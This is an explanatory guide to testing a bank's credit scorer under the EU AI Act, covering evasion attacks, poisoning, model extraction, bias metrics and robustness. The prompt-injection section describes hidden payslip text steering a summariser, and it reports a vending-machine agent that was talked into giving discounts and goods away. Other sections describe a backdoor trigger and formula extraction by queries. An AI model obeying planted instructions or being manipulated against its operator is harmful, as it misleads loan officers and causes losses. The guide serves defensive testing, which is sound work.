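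Using the same step size for every field also causes trouble because the fields have different units. A step of 0.1 meant 100 euros of income but a tenth of a month in the number of months overdrawn, which are hardly comparable. A sensible tester gives each field its own limit, based on how much an attacker could change it without being caught.

In this case the attack still works after the correction. With *d* fixed at 2, the scorer refuses the applicant once reported income falls below about 2,847 euros, so understating income by about 153 euros is enough. In other cases, the only change that works produces an impossible record, and counting it as a successful attack makes the scorer look weaker than it is.

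The opposite mistake, overestimating the scorer's robustness, is probably more dangerous. If the tester runs an attack designed for images and discards every impossible record, few may remain, and the scorer looks robust only because the attack was weak. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built a gradient attack that follows the rules of tabular data. It cut accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks. They then added a search method that needs no gradients, and the combination beat every other attack in 17 of 20 settings.

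The same three researchers used the combined attack in *TabularBench* (2024), which compared more than 200 deep-learning models across five uses in finance, healthcare and security. It remains a useful record of how to test such models, but it is now two years old. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets. They measured how often the attacks succeeded and added a second criterion, how conspicuous the altered records were. Both would matter to a bank, because a fraud analyst may catch an altered record that gets past the scorer.

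Many lenders use models made of decision trees, which need a different search method. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a boundary, then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives projected gradient descent no direction to follow. A tester who didn't know this could report that the model resisted every attack when the search had never moved from its starting point.

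### The result for the bank's scorer

Suppose the bank's main worry is someone with access to the supplier's systems. The test plan assumes that this person knows the model and can change reported income by up to 3% and any payment date by up to two days, but must keep the account balances consistent. The bank runs the attack on its test set of 1,000 past applicants, all of whom repaid.

On unaltered data the scorer approves 890 of them, so its clean accuracy is 89%. The attack finds a permitted change that gets 190 of those 890 refused. That leaves 700 correct approvals, for a robust accuracy of 70%. The attack success rate is 190 out of 890, or about 21%.

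Reporting only the attack success rate can make a bad scorer look good. A scorer that approved just 500 of the 1,000 applicants, all with scores far above the cut-off, might have an attack success rate of zero, but its robust accuracy would be only 50%. Because of sampling error, a rate of 70% measured on 1,000 applicants is compatible with a rate of roughly 67% to 73% among similar borrowers under the same attack.

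The bank has tested for sabotage, in which an attacker gets good applicants refused. A disgruntled employee or an extortionist might do this, but fraud, in which the attacker wants a bad application approved, is more common. To test for fraud, the bank needs a second test set, made up of borrowers who did not repay, and should count how many of the correct refusals an applicant could turn into approvals. The changes permitted in this test should also differ, because an applicant controls the form and their own account but not the supplier's computers.

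The overall figure of 70% also conceals whether the 190 lost approvals fall equally on groups A and B, which takes a separate analysis.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The 190 successful attacks are proven failures, because the tester has each altered record and can run it again. The search failed to overturn the other 700 approvals, but a better search might succeed. The attack therefore gives an upper bound of 70% on robust accuracy for the tested applicants.

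In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. They broke six completely and one partly, mostly because the defences hid the gradient that attacks rely on without removing the weakness. AESIA still recommends defensive distillation, a way of training one model on another's outputs, although Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2017. A provider's record of having followed this advice would therefore be poor evidence of resilience. The tester should assume that the attacker knows about the defence and design the attack around it.

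Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving mathematically that no permitted change can overturn a decision. For small neural networks and many tree models, solver software can sometimes check every permitted change. If it certified 640 of the bank's correct approvals under the same limits, the true robust accuracy would lie between 64% and 70%.

Larger models often need an indirect method. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common decision. That decision cannot change as long as the total change to the input is smaller than the radius

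*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*q*₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *q*₁ is the probability of the most common decision among the noisy copies, and *q*₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius grows as *q*₁ rises or *q*₂ falls. When there are only two possible decisions, the formula reduces to *R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*q*₁).

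If we add noise with a standard deviation of 200 euros to the toy applicant's income and keep the overdrawn months constant, the formula approves about 77.7% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.777) is about 0.76, so *R* is about 153 euros, which is the distance to the cut-off found earlier. The match is exact because the toy formula is so simple. For complicated models, the certified radius is usually smaller than the real one.

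The certificate covers only the majority vote, so the bank would have to use that vote for real decisions and score each applicant many times. Software can only estimate *q*₁ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated high probability. The method's distance measure also suits continuous quantities such as income better than categories such as type of employment. For many credit scorers, a strong attack plus an exact check of whatever a solver can handle will be more informative.

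### Testing for poisoning

In a poisoning test, the tester copies the training data, adds or alters a small share of the records, trains a new model on the modified copy, and compares it with the original model. Repeating this with, say, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the records added or altered shows how much tampering the training process can withstand.

Some poisoning makes the whole model worse, which ordinary accuracy tests may catch, but a backdoor is harder to find. Suppose a fraudster gets several hundred invented borrowers into the training data, each with a monthly payment of exactly 17.31 euros and a perfect repayment record. The scorer may learn to approve almost anyone with that payment. Its accuracy on normal applicants barely changes, because none of them has that payment. The tester therefore needs to measure both the scorer's accuracy on clean data and the share of bad applications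 it approves once they contain the trigger, in this case the 17.31-euro payment.

The bank doesn't know what trigger a real attacker would choose, so a test with invented triggers mainly evaluates the bank's defences. AESIA's guide lists several defences. The bank can keep every data source under version control, watch for changes in the distribution of each field, and check whether adding a batch of records makes the trained model less accurate. It can also screen for outliers, though the guide warns against deleting them before working out what they are. In credit data, outliers may well be the records of seasonal workers whose incomes are real.

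Model poisoning reaches the bank through a component that somebody else trained. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist item on how providers check the integrity of such components. Providers commonly compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. A match shows that nobody changed the file on the way, but the model may already have been poisoned when the publisher listed it. The bank still has to test how the component behaves, for example by checking that small changes to a payee's name don't produce strange results.

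The source of the component affects how much help the bank can demand. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers, but exempts those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the bank downloads an open-source transaction sorter, it may have nobody to ask for the training data.

### Testing for leaks through the model

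A model can reveal information through its ordinary answers. The toy formula has three parameters, so an attacker may need only three answers to recover it. Suppose the system returns the exact probability, and the attacker enters an income of 1,000 euros with no overdrawn months, then 2,000 with none, then 1,000 with one. Converting the three probabilities back into *z* gives 0, 1 and −0.5. The first two answers show that each extra 1,000 euros adds 1 to *z*, the first and third show that each overdrawn month subtracts 0.5, and the constant must then be −1. The attacker now has the whole formula and can calculate exactly how much false income to claim.

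This is model extraction. AESIA suggests rounding the outputs or adding noise, and limiting the number of queries from each source. In the toy case, rounding the probabilities to two decimal places does little, as the attacker still estimates the two effects at about 0.99 and −0.49. Returning only "approved" or "refused" helps more, though an attacker with enough queries could still find the cut-off. For a real scorer, a tester trains copies on the system's answers to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and measures how often each copy agrees with the original on new applicants.

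Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the bank's case, finding the record there would reveal that the person once had a loan. The tester runs the attack on an equal mix of training records and comparable new ones, so 50% accuracy is no better than chance. Even when average accuracy is near 50%, the attack can still identify a few people with near certainty. A better test is to count how many training records the attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of the new ones, such as 1%.

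Removing names from the training data doesn't rule out membership inference. In AESIA's public-aid example, the provider treats it as a relevant risk even though its ten years of records are anonymous. The provider uses differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single record has much influence on the result.

Copying the scorer's formula doesn't change what the scorer does, just as the penetration tester didn't change it by opening the applicant's file. But Article 15(5) names confidentiality attacks, and a stolen formula makes evasion much easier. A provider would struggle to justify leaving confidentiality attacks out of its tests.

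### Prompt injection and agents

The bank's scorer takes numbers and returns a number, but suppose the bank adds a language model that summarizes applicants' letters and payslips for the loan officer. An applicant could then hide a sentence in a payslip, in white text on a white background, that tells the model to describe the finances as excellent. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as information. In the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instruction into the system, from indirect injection, where the instruction arrives inside a document or web page, as it does with the payslip.

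The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but it seems to fall within "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". To test for it, the bank would plant instructions in a set of realistic documents and count how often the model follows them. It should also check that the model still summarises documents without planted instructions properly, since a model that produced no summaries would pass the first test. The model can produce different summaries of the same document, so each case needs several runs. The tester should also reword instructions the model doesn't follow and try again, as an attacker would.

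A low success rate per attempt may not be reassuring. If a planted instruction works 7% of the time and an applicant can try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 52%, assuming the attempts are independent.

A successful attack on an agent can do more harm, because agents can send messages, change records or make payments. A tester puts the agent in an isolated copy of its working environment, with fake accounts and money, and records what it does. The agent's actions matter more than its text, because it may write a refusal and still transfer the money. The test should also cover long sequences of individually harmless steps, and check whether the agent has access to tools that its task doesn't require.

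Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with an experiment that shows how hard it can be to distinguish using an AI agent from attacking it. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees obtained steep discounts by asking for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation 5. Everyone involved was allowed to talk to the agent, so the narrow reading of "unauthorised third party" would leave much of this outside Article 15(5). Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, and that its performance measures suit agents poorly.

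If the language model comes from another company, the bank may be unable to inspect its training or parameters. The recruitment checklist covers what the provider has disclosed about the model's vulnerabilities and what safeguards the contract contains. The bank should get this information before signing the contract.

### The draft standard and its alternatives

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 will contain the testing requirements if the draft is adopted in its current form. The free sample from CEN-CENELEC shows only the headings. The clause starts with general requirements, the events in a system's life that trigger a test, and the types of cybersecurity testing. It then has separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined or red-team testing, and ends with acceptance criteria. The adversarial testing section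 has subheadings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker knows.

The headings match the methods above fairly well. None is for prompt injection, although clause 10, on security measures, has a part on threats to generative models. According to the contents page, clause 11 takes up about three pages, and its acceptance criteria share a page with several other headings, so the clause is unlikely to contain pass marks for particular kinds of system. The introduction allows providers to use other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify this in the technical documentation.

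One European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), is already final. It sets out 13 principles for the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal, and the ninth is testing. It applies whether or not the Act classes a system as high-risk. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess a system against the standard. A bank could use the standard today as a baseline for its development process, but it would need something more detailed than this 16-page document to design an attack.

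*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is a report from the US standards agency NIST that provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It separates predictive from generative AI and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they target. The tampered feed in the bank's example would be an evasion attack that violates integrity. The taxonomy has no category for the Act's "model flaws" and sets no pass marks for tests.

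OWASP's AI testing guide is closer to a tester's manual. It has separate tests for evasion, poisoned training sets, membership inference, both forms of prompt injection, and the limits on what an agent may do. Neither the guide nor the NIST taxonomy has legal force in the EU, but a bank that starts testing now could describe its attacks in NIST's terms, take procedures from OWASP, and file the results under the headings of clause 11. It would then have less to redo when the final standard appears.

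## Testing accuracy and robustness without an attacker

A credit scorer can fail without being attacked, for example when a supplier sends a file late, a salary appears twice, or the bank starts lending to people who differ from its earlier borrowers. The first four paragraphs of Article 15 cover such failures and the scorer's ordinary mistakes. They are law and will bind the bank from December 2027. The European standard meant to support them, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft, according to its entry at the German standards institute DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

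### What Article 15(1) to (4) requires

Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Under Article 15(3), the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

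The Act defines almost none of these words. Article 3 defines "performance" as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, but it has no entry for accuracy, robustness, resilience or consistency, and no article says what level is appropriate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* adds "unexpected situations" to the list of things a system should withstand, which widens the duty without making it more precise. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it is unclear whether anyone is developing them, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

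The word "accuracy" is ambiguous. In statistics, it means the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission, in its request for standards, used it to mean a system's capability to perform its task and warned against confusing the two meanings. A bank therefore can't assume that a high percentage of correct predictions shows its system is accurate in the Commission's sense.

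It makes more sense to read "as resilient as possible" with the limit of technical feasibility in Article 9(5) than to take it literally, since the bank could always buy one more backup data feed. Even so, a bank that knew of a cheap fix for a fault and left it out would struggle to defend itself by pointing to a low error rate.

### Why the choice of accuracy metric is a value judgement

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. Most borrowers repay their loans, so predicting repayment has a milder version of this problem.

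The bank's test set of 1,000 repaying applicants can't show it, so suppose the bank assembles a second set of 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 900 repaid and 100 defaulted. The bank compares a strict cut-off, a lenient one, and no cut-off at all. Each default costs it 5,000 euros. A wrongly refused applicant costs the bank 500 euros in lost profit, but the applicant may lose much more, so the last row uses a total harm of 3,000 euros per wrong refusal.

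| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying applicants refused | 99 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Defaulters approved | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Cost, wrong refusal at 500 euros | 199,500 | 322,500 | 500,000 |
| Cost, wrong refusal at 3,000 euros | 447,000 | 435,000 | 500,000 |

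Approving everyone gives the highest plain accuracy. The strict cut-off gives the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for repayers and defaulters, and also the highest profit for the bank. The lenient cut-off is best once a wrong refusal counts for more than about 2,780 euros. The bank can't calculate whether a wrong refusal should count for that much, because the answer depends on how much an applicant's lost car or job matters compared with the bank's money. Defaults hurt borrowers too, which is a reason to count each default as more than 5,000 euros.

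The Act lets the provider choose its metrics, but Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to explain why they suit the system. A bank that counted only its own losses would have a weak explanation, since Article 9 is about risks to people.

Weighting the two errors against each other is controversial. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a single weighting factor assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject. The bank could instead report both error rates and set a limit for each. This is more transparent, but the limits still involve a value judgement, because allowing 11% of repayers to be refused and 30% of defaulters to be approved implies a view of which error is worse.

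The paper is a legal and technical analysis built around melanoma detection, and it does not survey what providers do. It makes a convincing case that the choice of metric can change which system looks best, but it leaves open whether documenting that choice would lead providers to choose better.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show sampling error, which testers often estimate by bootstrapping. The tester draws 1,000 applicants at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculates the metric, and does this thousands of times. For the scorer's 89% accuracy on the original test set, the middle 95% of results would run from roughly 87% to 91%.

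The scorer also outputs a probability, which can be wrong even when the decision is right. Buscemi and colleagues include a calibration check in their list of assessment activities. If the scorer is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.73 will repay. Calibration matters to a loan officer who uses the score to decide which borderline files to open.

### Deciding what the scorer must withstand

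The claim "the scorer is robust" is too vague to test. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) split it into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what"), and which disturbances must it withstand ("robustness to what")? They argue that the answers depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

A testable claim for the bank might be that the current version of the scorer still approves at least 85% of repaying applicants when one month of their transactions is missing. This specifies the version, the behaviour, the disturbance and the acceptance threshold. The bank should also write down the operating conditions it assumes, such as personal loans to residents with at least a year of account history, because a good result for these people is weak evidence of how the scorer performs for recent arrivals with three months of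 history.

To show how much context matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two earlier studies of medical image classifiers. Both classifiers were neural networks that looked for disease, but their tests had almost nothing in common. One team built a detector for kidney cancer in tissue images and tested it with six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. Another trained a detector for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays.

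The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The kidney cancer team also trained its system on one image collection and tested it on another, from Aachen, so a change of population was relevant to that system too. The two studies show which tests each team chose to run, and these may differ from the tests each system needed.

Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to fix the terms and principles, and standards for each domain to list the likely disturbances and suitable tests. They also want the European standards bodies to run a repository of methods, benchmarks and supervised test environments, to which providers could add methods and experience. This would help a bank that uses decision trees, since the only robustness document Europe had adopted when they wrote covers neural networks.

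The group based its proposal on the research literature, the Act and the Commission's request for standards, and has not tested it. Banks may not want to describe their failures in a repository their competitors can read. The entries would also be only informative, so following one would not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can.

### Creating the disturbances and measuring the loss

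Suppose the supplier's error logs show missing months, duplicated salaries and occasional outages. The tester recreates each fault in copies of the 1,000 test records, scores every applicant again, and compares each decision with the one made from the clean record.

| Disturbance | Approvals lost | Approvals gained | Approved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 890 |
| One month of transactions missing | 40 | 10 | 860 |
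| Salary payments recorded twice | 0 | 60 | 950 |
| No feed, scored on the form alone | 150 | 30 | 770 |

With a month missing, accuracy falls from 89% to 86%, just above the 85% the bank claims. The net loss is 3 percentage points, but 50 decisions changed. Because the tester scored the same people twice, the loss can be estimated more precisely than either accuracy figure. Allowing for sampling error, it is between about 1.6 and 4.4 points.

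The duplicated salaries seem to make the scorer more accurate. In the toy formula, *z* = −1 + *m* − 0.5*d*, an applicant who earns 2,000 euros and was overdrawn in two months has a repayment probability of 0.50 and is refused. Recording the salary twice raises the probability to 0.88. Everyone in this test set repaid, so each extra approval counts as correct, but the same fault would make the scorer approve people who can't afford the loan. The tester therefore needs to run every disturbance on defaulters too, and to treat unexplained gains in accuracy as seriously as losses.

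The strength of a disturbance to the input matters as much as its type. If applicants in the logs are rarely missing more than one month of data, the tester might try removing one, two, four and six months and plot the accuracy at each level. A gradual decline is reassuring, but if accuracy drops suddenly at two months, the bank can see where the scorer should stop deciding on its own.

Deleting data at random can make the test too easy, because real faults cluster. When one bank's connection to the supplier fails, all its customers lose the same month of data, and if that bank serves mostly farmers, the harm falls mostly on farmers. The tester should replay some real incidents as well as introducing random faults.

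Changes in the population need a different technique, since no field is wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the scorer is right about 80% of them and 90% of the rest. If the self-employed share grows to 30%, overall accuracy drops from 89% to 87% although the model has not changed. This assumes that the scorer does as well within each group as before, but a recession could change who repays. The bank should therefore also train a version on older loans and test it on the most recent ones to see how quickly the scorer goes out of date.

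### Testing the fallback plan

Article 15(4) allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to stop operating safely when something abnormal happens. Providers can choose other methods, but an untested backup is poor evidence of resilience.

To try it, the bank can use chaos engineering, a method from Buscemi and colleagues' list that involves deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. In an isolated copy, the tester cuts off the feed, delays it by six hours, and then makes it send yesterday's data with today's date. The last fault is the most instructive because a simple check that data has arrived would miss it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* has two useful questions here: which classes of failure has the provider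 tested, and how does it detect each one while the system is running?

Suppose a bank plans to pass applications to loan officers whenever the feed fails. It receives 2,000 applications a day, and its ten officers can each review 20. Even if the switch to manual review works, it may leave 1,800 people waiting, or officers may approve files they haven't read. A realistic test therefore includes the officers and a normal day's volume.

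A second feed is a good backup only if it fails at different times from the first. If each feed is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down about 0.01% of the time. If both suppliers rent servers in the same data centre, the figure could be close to 1%. The tester should trace each feed to its source before relying on the 0.01% figure.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for treating robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, with redundancy and fail-safes as the main remedies. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. This happened without any part breaking, and a backup copy would have behaved the same way. The criticism applies more to the remedies the Act names than to its general duty, since Article 15(4) expressly includes faults that arise from interaction with people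 or other systems. A bank can face a similar problem when a competitor tightens its cut-off and the applicants that competitor refuses come to the bank instead.

### Repeating the tests after release

The competitor's change would appear first as drift, a gradual change in the data the scorer receives or in how that data relates to repayment. Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index:

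PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) · ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of applicants in band *i* when the bank built the scorer, and *a*ᵢ is the share now. Suppose the shares with low, middle and high incomes were 30%, 40% and 30%, and are now 40%, 40% and 20%. The index is 0.1 · ln(0.4/0.3) − 0.1 · ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.07. A common rule of thumb, which no article of the Act mentions, is that values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 need investigation.

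The index reacts within days but doesn't show whether the scorer makes more mistakes. The bank needs repayment records to find that out, and these take months or years to arrive. They also cover only the people it approved, so the bank can count defaults but can't know which refused applicants would have repaid. One remedy is to approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and track whether they repay. The bank will lose money on some of them, and it should keep the loans small enough not to harm those who can't repay.

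Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, a new deployment setting or a robustness failure. For the bank, a new version of the supplier's feed should count as an important change, even if the model itself has not changed.

### From test results to an audit

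That catalogue, published in October 2026, distinguishes a robustness test, which produces evidence, from a robustness audit, which assesses whether the evidence supports a stated claim. The bank's table of disturbances could be correct in every cell and still fail an audit, for example if the tester left out a common fault or used an old version of the scorer.

The researchers began with 2,890 records from literature searches, kept 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements from them. These cover matters such as the scope of the claim, the quality of the test data, access for auditors, and logs that let someone reconstruct a failure. They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings in the 128 valid responses, 81% expressed agreement, and every requirement had at least 72% support.

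The high agreement is weak evidence here. For example, 87.5% agreed that auditors should check data quality, but few people would object to that. About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, so they may also have been unusually keen on audits. The literature search required terms such as "interview" or "survey", which probably excluded some technical work on robustness.

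The most useful result for the bank may be the 44th requirement, which came from two written comments. Under it, auditors must identify external models, data and services, assess how their failure could affect the system, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion. The transaction feed is one such dependency. Nobody rated this requirement because the researchers added it after the survey.

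The catalogue is still only a list of what an audit should cover. The researchers have not used it in a real audit, checked whether two auditors using it would reach the same conclusion, or mapped it systematically to the Act. A bank could use it to find gaps in its test plan, but completing the list would not prove compliance with Article 15.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Some failures should be so rare that a test may find none. Suppose the tester replays 300 faults drawn at random from the supplier's log, and each time the scorer passes every affected application to a loan officer, as it should. This result does not prove that the failure rate is zero.

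Let *r* be the true failure rate. The chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, if the trials are independent. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the scorer really mishandled 1% of such faults, all 300 trials would pass slightly less than one time in twenty. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

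The calculation depends on how the tester chose the trials. Replaying one fault 300 times counts as one trial if the system always responds in the same way. Three hundred applications from a single outage are not independent either. If the first run finds four failures and the developers repair them, a clean second run on the same 300 faults mainly shows that the repairs worked. The bank needs a fresh sample to calculate a new bound. The bound also covers only faults like those in the log, not kinds of failure the supplier has never had.

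Random testing measures how often failures occur among ordinary inputs, so its results do not carry over to an attacker, who needs only one input that works and can use it every time. For example, the poisoned scorer from the previous section approves almost anyone with a monthly payment of exactly 17.31 euros. If one ordinary applicant in 10,000 has that payment, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one, but the fraudster who planted the trigger will use it in every application.

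If the tester runs one fixed attack on 300 randomly chosen applicants and it never works, that attack's success rate against similar applicants is probably below 1%, but a different attack could still succeed against all of them.

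## Testing for demographic bias in normal operation

A credit scorer can be accurate overall, handle every fault in the supplier's log, and still refuse creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another. The duties to check for this difference are law but won't bind the bank until December 2027, and the European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. A related rule already permits the use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

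### What the articles require

Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine its data sets for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. Neither sets a threshold below which the provider may ignore a bias.

Under Article 10(3), the data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The European Commission's consolidated text allows a provider to meet this standard by combining several data sets. If 2% of the bank's applicants have a disability, a representative test set of 1,000 includes only 20 of them, too few to measure their error rate reliably. The bank can keep this set for its overall figures and add a second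 one with several hundred disabled applicants.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to report the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The Act doesn't explain when that is, but a provider that has measured a clear gap between groups in a credit scorer would struggle to justify leaving it out. The instructions go to deployers, so an applicant who is refused credit can't demand the figures under this article.

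### How non-discrimination law bears on the metric

None of these articles specifies a fairness metric. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus didn't add one, and that the choice depends on providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, the interpretation of EU non-discrimination law. The assessment list from Buscemi and colleagues doesn't specify one either. One of its two fairness tests checks for groups missing from the data, and the other checks that the provider has applied fairness metrics to protected groups.

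Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, for example by subtracting points from women's scores. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. The rule is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. "Refuse everyone below 0.70" is a neutral rule, so a dispute over the bank's scorer would most likely concern indirect discrimination.

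The protected traits depend on the setting. EU employment directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For loans, older directives cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex, but the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 adds a wider ban on discrimination, which includes age and disability. That directive still allows different loan conditions where objective criteria justify them.

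A fairness metric can't determine whether a difference in outcomes between groups is lawful. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness metric, and may accept the disadvantage caused by a system that fails one if the practice is justified and proportionate. A student thesis by Deman (2026), *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, similarly argues that the Act as a whole is product-safety law suited to reducing bias in the technical sense, and that discrimination remains a matter for existing non-discrimination rules.

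Testers can still use the legal test to decide which numbers to collect. A difference in approval rates is evidence of a disadvantage. The bank would probably reply that fewer people in group B repay. A difference in approval rates among applicants who did repay weakens that reply but doesn't defeat it, since some of them may have looked risky on fair evidence. If people in group B repay more often than their scores predict, the bank would struggle to defend the difference, because its scorer underrates them.

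### Four ways to measure a gap

In the formulas below, P(*x* | *y*) means the share of people with property *y* who also have property *x*.

- The selection-rate difference is P(approved | A) − P(approved | B). If it is zero, the scorer has statistical parity.
- The equal-opportunity gap is P(approved | repays, A) − P(approved | repays, B). It ignores defaulters.
- Equalised odds holds if the equal-opportunity gap is zero and P(approved | defaults, A) = P(approved | defaults, B).
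- Calibration within groups holds if P(repays | score *s*, A) = P(repays | score *s*, B) = *s* for every score *s*. This applies the previous section's calibration check to each group separately.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 900 in group A and 800 in group B would repay. These shares, 90% and 80%, are the groups' base rates. The scorer approves 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds.

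| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 810 of 900 | 720 of 800 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Approval rate | 85% | 80% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95.3% | 90% |

The approval rates differ by 5 points, and no adjustment can remove that difference while equalised odds holds. Let π be a group's base rate, *t* the share of repayers approved and *f* the share of defaulters approved. The approval rate is π*t* + (1 − π)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the selection-rate difference is

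(π_A − π_B) · (*t* − *f*) = 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05

If a credit scorer approves the same share of repayers (*t*) and the same share of defaulters (*f*) in both groups, the groups' approval rates match only if their repayment rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the scorer approves defaulters as readily as repayers, which makes it useless. The bank could approve more people in group B until the approval rates match, but the error rates would then differ between the groups.

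Calibration conflicts with a stronger form of equalised odds, in which the error rates match at every possible cut-off. Repayers would then have the same average score *u* in both groups, and defaulters the same average score *v*. In a calibrated scorer, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

π = π*u* + (1 − π)*v*, which gives π / (1 − π) = *v* / (1 − *u*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a perfect scorer, which gives every repayer 1 and every defaulter 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both properties can hold at a single cut-off, so a tester who checks only the bank's current cut-off may miss the conflict.

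The bank therefore has to choose its main measure, as well as its thresholds, before it sees the results. The equal-opportunity gap is a sensible choice for this scorer because the main harm to applicants is a wrong refusal. The bank should also report the other measures, particularly calibration, which affects whether it can justify a gap. It should be cautious about the base rates because they come from people who got loans and may partly reflect how the bank chose those people.

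### Choosing groups and intersections

The groups to test should include, at a minimum, those defined by the grounds in non-discrimination law. The bank may want to add others, such as the self-employed, because a fault in the model might affect them or because they might overlap heavily with a protected group.

Testing one trait at a time can hide a gap. Suppose the scorer assesses four equal-sized groups of applicants who would all repay, and it approves 95% of younger men, 85% of older men, 85% of younger women and 95% of older women. The approval rate is 90% for men, women, younger people and older people. The 10-point differences appear only when the tester combines sex and age.

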